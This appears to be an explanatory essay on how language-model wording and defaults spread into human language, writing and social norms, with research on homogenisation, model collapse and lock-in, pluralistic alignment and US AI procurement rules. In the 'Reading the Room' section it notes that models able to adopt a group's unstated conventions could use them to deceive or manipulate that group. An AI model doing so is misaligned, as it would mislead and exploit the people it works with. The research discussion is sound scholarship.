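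Some people adopt generated wording more readily than others. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite research in which reviewers for AI conferences submitted more model-written text close to the deadline and when they felt less confident. In complaints to a US federal agency, people from less educated areas used models somewhat more. A model can help these people write in an official style that nobody taught them, but it also ties their writing more closely to the models' standard wording.

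### How small steps add up

Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that modest but steady uptake can have a large cumulative effect. A simple formula illustrates this. Let *x*(*t*) be the share of circulating stories about new parents in which the mother gives up her job, after *t* periods. Let *m* be that share among the stories a model writes, and *u* the proportion of circulating stories that people replace with the model's in each period. Then

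*x*(*t*+1) = (1 − *u*)·*x*(*t*) + *u*·*m*

If the share starts at 60%, the model's share is 95% and uptake is 5%, the share rises to 61.75% after one period (0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 95%). That rise of under two points would be hard to detect. But each period closes 5% of the remaining gap, so the share reaches 82.5% after twenty periods. The table shows how the result depends on uptake.

| Uptake per period | After 1 period | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
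|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 66.4% | 73.8% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 67.0% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 95.0% |

These numbers are invented, and the formula rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model's share and the rate of uptake stay constant, that people take up the model's stories without preferring one kind, that those stories stay in circulation as long as any others, and that nothing else affects the share. If people rejected most of the stories in which the mother leaves her job, *m* would have to be the share among the stories they kept. That share could be below 60%, and the old pattern would then weaken.

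Other social changes could also hide the model's effect. Suppose changing attitudes would have lowered the share by 1.75 points in the first period without the model. The two effects would cancel out, and the share would stay at 60%. Anyone counting stories might conclude that the model had no influence, when it had sustained a norm that would otherwise have weakened.

### Words that spread from models to people

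Liapis and Panagopoulos arrange the possible effects by depth, and the evidence becomes weaker as the effects get deeper.

| Level | What would change | Evidence so far, in their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Words | How often people use particular words | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English |
| Phrases and templates | Stock phrases and the usual structure of a type of text | Emerging |
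| Framing and argument | The perspectives and kinds of argument people use | Experiments that cover single sessions |
| Concepts | Definitions, distinctions and the conclusions people draw from them | None |

Assumptions about what counts as a family or who should give up a job belong mostly to the two deepest levels. Research on vocabulary is therefore useful mainly because it can show whether people pick up anything from models at all.

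The largest studies use scientific papers. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It estimates that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on at least 40% in some groups of papers.

Much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths, they extended each word's trend from before ChatGPT and measured how far its actual use exceeded the projection. In an earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic, and two-thirds of them were verbs, whereas the surge of new vocabulary during the Covid pandemic consisted of words that named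 things, such as "remdesivir".

A newer estimate is much higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed 1.2 million full papers and found such signs in 89% of those from December 2025. For example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of that month's abstracts, compared with a projected 33%. Even if every abstract that a model had edited contained the word, models must have edited at least (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or about 25%, of the abstracts. Combining hundreds of words raises that minimum. The estimate depends on extending a 2018–2022 trend by three years, though surveys in which scientists report their own use also give high figures.

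Before 2023, authors in countries where most people are not native English speakers used these marker words much less often than native speakers did. By 2025, they used them almost as often. Many of them probably welcomed help with their English, since reviewers and editors expect fluent writing. Even so, this is a clear case of separate groups moving towards one way of writing.

The change also extends beyond abstracts, the part of a paper that authors are most likely to polish. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 20 words that models favour and found that, between 2015 and 2025, their frequency rose by 131% in the main text of preprints and by 128% in abstracts.

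Written text cannot show whether people have started using these words themselves. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) points out that the surplus includes both text that a model drafted or edited and text by people whose own vocabulary has changed. Spontaneous speech separates the two better, because people cannot paste a model's words into a live conversation.

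Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). The paper's latest version covers 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation up to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison from other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" occurred in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was only 9% in a sample of podcasts on all subjects, and there was a slight fall in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly.

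The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given synonym 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% if the chatbot had used the alternative. Only 15 people had noticed anything unusual about its vocabulary. The experiment shows that people can pick up a chatbot's wording without being aware of it. However, the researchers did not test participants again days later, and choosing "mug" over "cup" doesn't express a view about how people should live.

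*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises research that traces the overuse of these words to training on human feedback, not to the original training text. The usage that spread from ChatGPT to podcasts therefore more likely reflects a recent preference of the people who rated its answers than a legacy of older writing.

### How "delve" fell out of favour

In March and April 2024, researchers publicised several words as signs of ChatGPT use. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, examined about 1.3 million preprint abstracts and found that "delve", "intricate" and similar words began to decline in April. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. It is so common that it would hardly make a reader suspicious.

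Another research team attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have caused a later drop, and conclude that authors had started to remove the words or choose different output. The timing supports them for the first weeks of the decline. In podcasts, Yakura and colleagues found that "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below its level before ChatGPT, by 35% in the sample of all subjects. By then OpenAI's newer models had also largely stopped using the word, so the change in the models and people's avoidance of the word may both have contributed.

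People can only avoid language-model wording that they recognise. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, followed 638,937 preprint abstracts up to April 2026. While "delve" rose and fell, "across" kept spreading, words became longer and sentences had fewer layers of nested clauses. The researchers do not attribute any single change to language models, but all of these trends shifted after ChatGPT's release. The words that models favour also change. According to *Beyond Via* (2026), newer models tend to put "via" and "beyond" in titles, and authors' use of both words rose clearly above the expected level only from 2025.

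The assumption that a mother will give up her job is more like "across" than "delve", because readers have met it all their lives and have no reason to associate it with a chatbot. People are therefore unlikely to drop it out of embarrassment, as they did with "delve".

### Writing that becomes more alike

Most of the evidence on more than single words comes from experiments with writing assistants. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one about their favourite food, one about a celebrity they admired, one about a festival, and one asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided, and the others received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

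With the assistant's suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. Both their subjects and their style changed, and some described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. Both groups wrote faster with the assistant, but the Americans gained more, presumably because they had less to correct.

The four groups had only 24 to 36 people each. The finished texts also contained GPT-4o's words, so the experiment does not show that the Indian participants would write differently afterwards. That limitation matters less for the spread of a norm, because other people read the finished text. A developer who later collected one of these festival descriptions would probably classify it as an Indian source, even though a model with a Western bias had written part of it.

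Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review similar evidence about language, opinions and reasoning. In one study they cite, college application essays written by models resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less than essays written by people. In another, writing on Reddit and in scientific papers became less varied as the use of models spread. Sourati and colleagues accept that models can make communication more efficient and friendlier, but argue that writing is converging on the habits of English-speaking and wealthier populations rather than a neutral middle.

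They also describe a feedback loop in which people absorb the patterns that models already favour, making those patterns more dominant. They infer this loop from separate studies of what models write and how people write. The studies of word use support part of it, but nobody has followed an opinion or a definition from a model's answer to a community's ordinary usage and back into a model.

### Training on text that models helped to write

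As Liapis and Panagopoulos recount, Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when developers train models indiscriminately on other models' output, the rare cases in the original data disappear. Researchers call this model collapse.

Rare cases disappear first because a sample can miss them entirely. Suppose 1% of texts about weddings mention a husband who takes his wife's surname. A random sample of 100 such texts will not mention this about 37% of the time, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. A model trained only on a sample with no mentions has no example of the custom, and neither does a later model trained only on the first model's output. A sample can also contain too many mentions by chance, and a later sample can correct that error, but nothing in the loop can restore a custom that has vanished from the data.

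Decoding can steadily increase the majority's share. In the formula for uptake, a model that reproduced the current proportions exactly would have *m* equal to *x*, and a 60% share would stay at 60%. But at a temperature of 0.5, a 60% share of the probability becomes about 69% of the answers, if each story counts as a single choice. If developers retrained such a model on the current mix in every period and uptake was 5% each time, the share would reach about 72% after twenty periods. The rise would be slower than with a fixed model share of 95%, but it would continue towards 100%, and the minority's stories would eventually disappear.

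Developers can prevent collapse. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which models did not collapse when the researchers kept the real data and added generated data to it. In the wedding example, the original texts about husbands who change their surname would remain in every later corpus.

This remedy needs a supply of text that models have not influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that such a supply may no longer exist. A filter can remove machine-written pages, but it will keep a page by someone who formed her opinion after talking to a chatbot. Yakura and colleagues likewise conclude from their podcast data that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor. This is a reasonable warning, but their figures suggest that most speech has changed very little so far.

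### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the feedback loop between people and models could eventually entrench false beliefs in a whole population, so that contrary evidence would hardly change them. They support this with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

In the mathematical model, a group of people and one language model all estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round, every person makes a new, imprecise measurement. The language model combines everyone's current estimates and reports the result, which each person then combines with her own measurements. She mistakenly treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier estimate. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and becomes overconfident. The language model learns from her overconfident estimate,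 and its next report overstates the certainty even more.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the language model gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the report, where 1 means as much weight as her own estimate. With *N* participants, including the language model, lock-in occurs when

(*N* − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which recycled confidence is multiplied each time it passes from the people to the language model and back. If it is 1 or less, new measurements eventually outweigh the recycled confidence and everyone approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates at a steady rate. Chance errors in the early rounds then determine where beliefs settle, and the probability of reaching the truth is zero.

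With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 in both directions are enough. Having millions of users does not necessarily make lock-in almost certain for a chatbot, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people usually give each voice less weight as a group grows. If the language model simply averaged its 100 users, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the left side would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the language model more than themselves.

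This model applies only to quantities that have a true value, such as the percentage of neighbours who would object to wives working, and not to whether wives should work. A population could therefore become locked into a false belief about its own opinions. Under Bicchieri's definition, beliefs about other people's expectations help to keep a norm in force. The Oregon landlords formed a false belief of this kind without computers when they overestimated one another's objections to unmarried couples.

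In the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert authority that got its views from the group without the group knowing. On each of four topics, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations, the simulated people repeatedly consulted the authority and updated their opinions. On all four, divided opinions became tightly clustered near one end of the scale. The result illustrates the mechanism but is weak evidence about people, because one model played every part, nobody received new facts, and models that imitate a group usually vary less than its real members do.

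### Could different users or topics explain the drops?

The evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used software to extract the concepts in the users' messages and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted a set of messages as diverse if two concepts chosen from it at random usually came from distant branches. Their main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

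If the loop reduces diversity, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when OpenAI replaces a model version with a newer one trained on more recent human data. This happened on the main measure at all three replacement dates in the data. Over the whole year, however, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

A change in who used the site could produce the same drops. If a new version attracted hundreds of students with the same ethics assignment, diversity would fall even if no existing user had changed. To check this, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity, date, language and conversation length. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six of their measures, but the difference was statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 of these users, it fell just short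 of significance (*p* = 0.07). New users are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but the evidence is much weaker once the analysis accounts for them, and these heavy users may not be typical.

Changes in topic are a more serious problem, because topic is not among the factors in this analysis. The measures also record which concepts people mention, not their opinions of them. A hundred messages that disagree about abortion would count as less diverse than a hundred that take the same conservative line on a hundred different subjects. A drop in measured diversity could simply mean that people were discussing fewer subjects, perhaps because an election dominated the news or because the new version handled some tasks better.

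Qiu and colleagues argue that such influences usually change gradually, whereas the trends turned abruptly. With only three dates, however, the timing could be a coincidence, and the researchers acknowledge that other events at about the same time could have affected their results. They say they do not know why the drops occurred.

Even if the new versions caused the drops, that would not prove the loop exists. Preference training might have made a version's answers more uniform, which might then have led its users to ask narrower follow-up questions, even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. A better test would randomly assign people to different versions and compare their opinions on the same questions over several months. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run such experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

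### What could interrupt the loop

People do not absorb everything that a model generates, as the decline of "delve" shows. An editor or a teacher can apply their own standards and reject a wording before it spreads. People may not do this often, since participants in the study by Röttger and colleagues usually left the model's paragraph unchanged. They are probably more selective when a wording attracts attention than when it repeats what everyone already assumes.

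New human writing can also keep a model from learning only from the output of earlier models. People still write about new events, new laws and their own lives, and some of what they write contradicts the defaults of existing models. Text from before ChatGPT is free of chatbots' influence, but it is a less satisfactory solution for norms because it gets older every year. A developer who gave it extra weight to prevent model collapse would also give extra weight to the norms of its time.

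Developers can also change a default deliberately. If they retrained the model in the first example so that the mother gave up her job in only 30% of its stories, the share in circulation would fall from 60% to about 41% after twenty periods, by the same formula. OpenAI's revisions of its Model Spec in 2026 show that a company can rewrite its guidance within weeks, far faster than most social norms change. Such updates weaken the argument that models must preserve the past, but the loop would remain and would spread the developer's choice instead of the inherited one.

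The history of standardised language is another reason for doubt. Liapis and Panagopoulos accept that print, dictionaries and schools standardised language long before AI, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno describe a similar loop in print, where books influenced what people thought, which in turn influenced what was worth printing. Yet moral views kept changing. Americans went on learning Lowth's rule against double negatives at school while their opinion on married women earning money reversed, and people on both sides of that question could argue in the same standard English.

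The comparison with print has limits. Printers copied finished texts, whereas a model composes new ones when somebody is looking for words. Liapis and Panagopoulos add that a few companies supply these suggestions to very large populations, and that users cannot inspect the choices behind them. Someone who reads a chatbot's story may not realise that it follows a default, whereas an eighteenth-century writer who disliked Lowth's rule knew which book it came from. Print also took generations to influence public opinion. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect language models to do so within years or months, which would leave less time to notice a mistake.

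They do not think homogenisation is inevitable. Varied requests, models from different cultures, personalised answers and distrust of algorithms could all weaken it, and a chatbot can introduce people to alternatives they would not otherwise have encountered. The growing diversity of the WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 is a possible example. Qiu and colleagues think users may have learned to use more of the models' capabilities.

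## Ways to change the defaults, and who may set them

Developers can change a model's defaults at every stage, from the training text to the screen that displays the answer. Some changes show users that more than one norm exists, and others replace one norm with another. If a company retrained its model so that fewer mothers in its stories gave up their jobs, the model would still have a default, and someone at the company would have chosen it.

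### Changing the text and the judges

The most direct way to weaken an old pattern is to reduce its share of the training text. Suppose 1% of texts about weddings mention a husband who takes his wife's surname, and a developer wants 10%. The developer can give each of those texts a weight of 11, since 11 ÷ (11 + 99) = 10%. But the model then processes those texts eleven times as often and is more likely to memorise them. Weighting also fails where text is very scarce, because repeating a few pages gives the model no new examples.

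Dating the text would preserve more information. If every document began with its year and publisher, a model could learn to associate the case against working wives with 1936. However, the makers of vintage models found it laborious to date text accurately. Developers would also still have to choose a default year for the model to assume when someone asks "What is marriage?" without giving one. The comparison of talkie with its modern twin also does not show how much of an old norm would survive a correction to an otherwise modern corpus.

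Developers can also widen the group of people who judge a model's answers. For PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and rate the replies. The researchers recorded who gave each rating and showed that the choice of raters affects which models appear best.

A varied group of raters is not enough to change a model's defaults if training averages their preferences. Suppose 90% of raters in one country prefer a story in which a wife keeps her job, and 90% in another prefer one in which she leaves it. If a developer pools equal numbers of raters from both, each story wins half the comparisons, and the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5), which is zero. Preference training then leaves the odds between the two stories where pretraining put them.

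### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means making a model serve people with different values instead of fitting it to one average set of preferences. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* also describes. An Overton pluralistic model, named after the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable, gives all reasonable views in one reply. A steerable model adopts the perspective the user or situation specifies. A distributional model gives each answer about as often as a chosen population would.

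The table applies each form to the 1936 poll question, with the published split of 82% to 18%.

| Form | What 100 people would get if they asked whether a wife should earn money |
|---|---|
| Overton | All 100 get the arguments on both sides |
| Steerable | Those who name a perspective, such as a bishop's or a feminist's, get an answer from within it |
| Distributional | About 82 get a "no" and 18 get a "yes" |

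The distributional form suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, and it would restore the minority stories that decoding removes. But it is a poor way to advise the woman herself, because the advice she got would depend on chance.

A developer must also choose whose opinions the model should represent. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between representing a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. A reply that represents American opinion well may still misrepresent the opinions of wives who already had jobs. The paper identifies an opportunity for research on models that present the range of views within one group.

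Current models cover only part of the range of viewpoints. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well eight models' replies to 60 questions represented their views. The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean a model covered every viewpoint.

Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, uses separate models to simulate different communities and a main model to combine their answers. Its developers can also make the combined answers reflect a particular population by weighting the community models, for instance by the numbers of Democrats and Republicans. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a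 single small model trained to give several perspectives without the extra community models.

Steerable models are hard to check because a model can reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how closely models followed the decision processes of different organisations. In one area, models had similar accuracy even though their scores for following the process were very different. A charity might therefore agree with all of a model's decisions on past applications and discover only in an unusual case that the model had been applying values other than its own.

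Like verbalized sampling, offering several answers takes more of the reader's time, and somebody must decide which views are reasonable enough to include. In 1936 they would probably have included the view that women teachers who married should be dismissed, but today they probably would not.

### Learning a group's norms on the spot

A model could instead learn the norms of the people it works with, as a new employee does. Offices and online forums have too many local conventions, and change them too quickly, for a training corpus to cover them all.

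In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn an unexplained rule from how others respond to them. A small model joined two others to discuss difficult exam questions. The other two followed a rule that nobody explained to the newcomer, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, they replied only "No response." If it followed the rule, they shared their reasoning, which improved its answers. The 48 rules were deliberately pointless so that the newcomer could not know them from pretraining.

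Giving the newcomer a record of the last ten discussions did not help much. The newcomer's accuracy stayed below 0.3, and even a version that used Claude Sonnet largely failed to follow the rules. Newcomers did better when an added component looked for the group's rule and edited their drafts to fit it, but success varied greatly with the type of rule and the model the component used.

The researchers then gave individual members habits that the group did not enforce, such as writing in lower case. Newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most. In one case the rule required a single symbol, but the newcomer's written version of the rule added another symbol and two words. Components that compared accepted replies with ignored ones reduced the copying but did not end it.

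Children copy pointless actions too, but less often when copying has a downside. To see whether models would also copy less, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer model to 200 words and gave the other models in its group wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply, by more than half for the model that had done best. The word limit itself may have hurt some answers, so copying may not explain the whole drop.

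These were artificial rules among three programs, but the same confusion could matter in a workplace. If every married woman in an office happens to work part-time, a model that drafts the rota could mistake this coincidence for a rule.

A model that learned norms perfectly would adopt a school board's ban on married teachers as readily as a rule about smiley faces, since it learns which norms a group enforces without learning whether the group should enforce them. Wynn and colleagues also warn that systems able to adopt unstated conventions could use them to deceive or manipulate a group.

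### Reasoning openly about identity

Developers usually try to reduce bias by making a model's answers depend less on a person's identity. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, argue that ignoring identity can also cause harm. One of their examples is a model that helps describe a child's behaviour for a diagnosis. Teachers and clinicians interpret the same distress differently in girls and boys, so a model that disregards the child's sex may miss the same cases of autism or ADHD that they do.

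In an approach called bias negotiation, a model considers which identities might matter, states what it is relying on and why, asks for missing information, and invites correction. If a girl wants career advice, the model might ask what she enjoys and whether she wants to know about obstacles women have met in a particular field, instead of giving her a list of caring professions.

The researchers tested whether models have the necessary social knowledge by having GPT-4o guess the sex of people who had written one-star reviews of doctors. When the prompt didn't mention emotion, the model guessed "woman" for 96% of the women's reviews and 90% of the men's, so its accuracy was 53%. When the prompt told it to consider emotion and style, accuracy rose to 62% overall and 70% on the 79 reviews for which the model cited such evidence.

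GPT-4o's expectations about angry men and women are therefore somewhat informative, but they are a weak basis for treating anyone differently. Even with the better prompt, the model misclassified 62% of the men as women. The first result is more relevant to defaults, because it shows that a model can default to one sex almost every time even without an instruction to consider gendered style.

In November 2024, the researchers also interviewed five chatbots about identity. The chatbots described group differences as tendencies and invited users to correct them, but they sometimes avoided hard choices by talking about fairness in general terms. Claude models at first insisted on treating each person as "a unique individual". These older chatbots' descriptions of their reasoning may differ from how they treated users. Bias negotiation can also burden users, who may have to answer personal questions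 before getting help with an email.

### Tools without a single voice

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the conversational format. A chatbot gives one reply that seems complete, which hides the perspectives it left out, whereas a search engine at least lists several sources. The cooperative question-and-answer format also makes it less obvious that a user can dispute the reply.

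They propose non-conversational tools, in which a user might move a slider, edit a rule or run a simulation instead of typing a request. They also propose components that institutions can inspect and combine, chatbots that offer several perspectives, and public policies that support all these designs. They mention Google's NotebookLM, which organises its answers around documents the user uploads and cites them.

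A story-writing tool could include a setting that lets writers choose how new parents in a story divide paid work. This would show writers that there is a choice to make, which is hidden in a finished story. But the setting would need a default, and many people would keep it.

Ghosh and colleagues present an argument; they did not test whether any of these designs changes what people consider normal. They accept that conversation helps language learners and some people with disabilities. They also acknowledge that new interfaces would reproduce many of the old harms if the same few companies controlled the computing power and data behind them.

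### Can any default be neutral?

A developer who adopts any of these remedies must still choose a year, a weighting of raters or the starting position of a control. Dunivin and colleagues conclude that no default is neutral. To answer a question about people, a model must treat some facts as relevant and leave out others. Ideas of what is relevant come from a culture, and any selection of facts helps some people more than others. Leaving identity out is also a choice, because the model then relies on its existing assumptions, as GPT-4o did with the reviews.

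The best reply is that procedures can be more or less fair even though outcomes are never neutral. A court's verdict favours one party, but the trial is fairer if both sides can speak and the judge is related to neither. Similarly, a developer can make its procedures fairer by publishing its rules, explaining them, consulting the people they affect and giving those people a way to object. It can also test whether a model treats opposing requests alike, for instance by asking for one essay in favour of wives' employment and another against it, and comparing the refusals and warnings.

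A fair procedure can still produce a bad rule. An honest vote among the people Gallup polled in 1936, for example, would have gone against working wives by more than four to one. Protecting the minority requires a prior commitment to a principle such as equal treatment, and people dispute those principles too. A fair procedure therefore doesn't make defaults neutral, but this doesn't mean that all defaults are equally partial. A published rule that people can challenge is better than an undisclosed one that they can't.

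### A married woman asks about a job

Suppose a married woman lives in a town where most people disapprove of wives who earn money. She asks a chatbot whether to accept a bookkeeping job. The chatbot could follow the local norm and advise her to decline, question the norm and urge her to accept, or report the norm and leave the decision to her.

If the model follows the norm, it helps to enforce it, and she may never learn that the advice came from the neighbours' opinions rather than from anything about the job. If the model questions the norm, she will have to face the gossip and her mother-in-law, while the developer will not. Reporting the norm gives her information she needs and leaves the choice to her, so it is the best default for this question.

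Even an inaccurate description of a norm can strengthen it. A chatbot that repeated the Oregon landlords' mistaken guesses about one another would have made those guesses more believable. A careful answer would therefore separate what people in the town think from what they believe others think, give the age of the evidence, and make clear when there is none. It would also cover the pay, the hours and her own wishes, because an answer only about the neighbours would imply that their approval is the main issue.

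The right response depends on the request. If she has decided and wants a letter of acceptance, the model should write one without mentioning the norm. If she asks whether the disapproval is justified, the model should give her the arguments, because a summary of local opinion would not answer her question. If a school board wants help drafting a rule to dismiss married teachers, the model has good reason to question the norm without being asked, because the people who would lose their jobs are not in the conversation.

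### Companies, users and consulted publics

Companies have the strongest practical claim to set defaults because they control training, can correct a mistake within weeks, and are responsible for the product. But nobody elected them, and a rule that protects a company's reputation may not protect the people it affects. OpenAI has published its Model Spec and Anthropic has published Claude's constitution, so outsiders can criticise the rules, but they can't vote on them.

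Users know their own circumstances best, which is a good reason to let the bookkeeper decide how much the neighbours matter. Users have a weaker claim to decide when an answer affects someone else, as with the school board. Letting users choose also does little about defaults they do not notice.

A third possibility is to consult the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the ideas in the resulting "collective constitution" overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on the company's, and did equally well in language and mathematics.

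The voting software, Polis, sorts participants into groups that vote alike and favours statements with support in every group. In essence, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. This prevents a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it also filters out disputes. Imagine that the public of 1936 had formed two groups with these opinions:

| Proposed rule | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Score |
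|---|---|---|---|
| Be honest | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Treat a wife's job as acceptable | 5% | 80% | 0.04 |
| Treat a wife's job as unacceptable | 95% | 20% | 0.19 |

Only honesty would have made it into the constitution. Working wives would not have been mentioned, so the default from the training text would have remained. This kind of consultation works best for principles that people already share. The company still chose whom to invite and how much agreement a rule needed. The participants were all from one country, although people elsewhere use the model.

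### Governments as buyers and regulators

Governments can claim a mandate from voters, at least in democracies, and can enforce what they decide. They also have political interests in what chatbots tell people. The United States has used its power as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles:

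- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality:** models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

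One reason the order gives is that an AI model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Gemini's historical images showed that this complaint is legitimate. But the order also counts concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as part of DEI, so it takes a position in a dispute that many Americans consider open. Under the order, a chatbot that explains why few wives had jobs in 1936 can cite employers' bans on married women as fact, but it is less clear whether it may call them systemic discrimination.

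The order tells officials to let vendors comply with the neutrality rule by revealing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, so in practice the rule is largely about disclosure. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (White House Office of Management and Budget, December 2025) sets out the details. Its version of the neutrality principle leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must request documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and must provide a way for users to report violations. They may also request the results of bias tests, including those that use paired political prompts. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

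Enforcement has since become milder and more definite. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of forbidden dogma. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials might treat a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological content, although state laws increasingly require such tests. The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it drops the ban on partisan judgments and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time.

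Critics welcomed the change but still found the clause vague. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who fears that officials could label content ideological as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that the shorter clause leaves less room for political misuse, but that an official could still pressure a company. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, and a formal rulemaking process will follow.

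The order was still in force in the autumn of 2026. On 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language and told them that compliance was mandatory, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it. These rules do not apply to chatbots sold to the public, but a company that does not want to maintain two versions might change its public chatbot too.

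Other governments regulate the public market directly. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent discrimination on grounds including sex, ethnicity and belief. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take account of where people will use the system. The Act has no general rule on ideological neutrality.

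A company that sells one model in all three markets may therefore have to meet three different standards, and its users may not know which one influenced an answer. The American guidance addresses this for federal agencies, which may ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to a model to comply with another government's rules.
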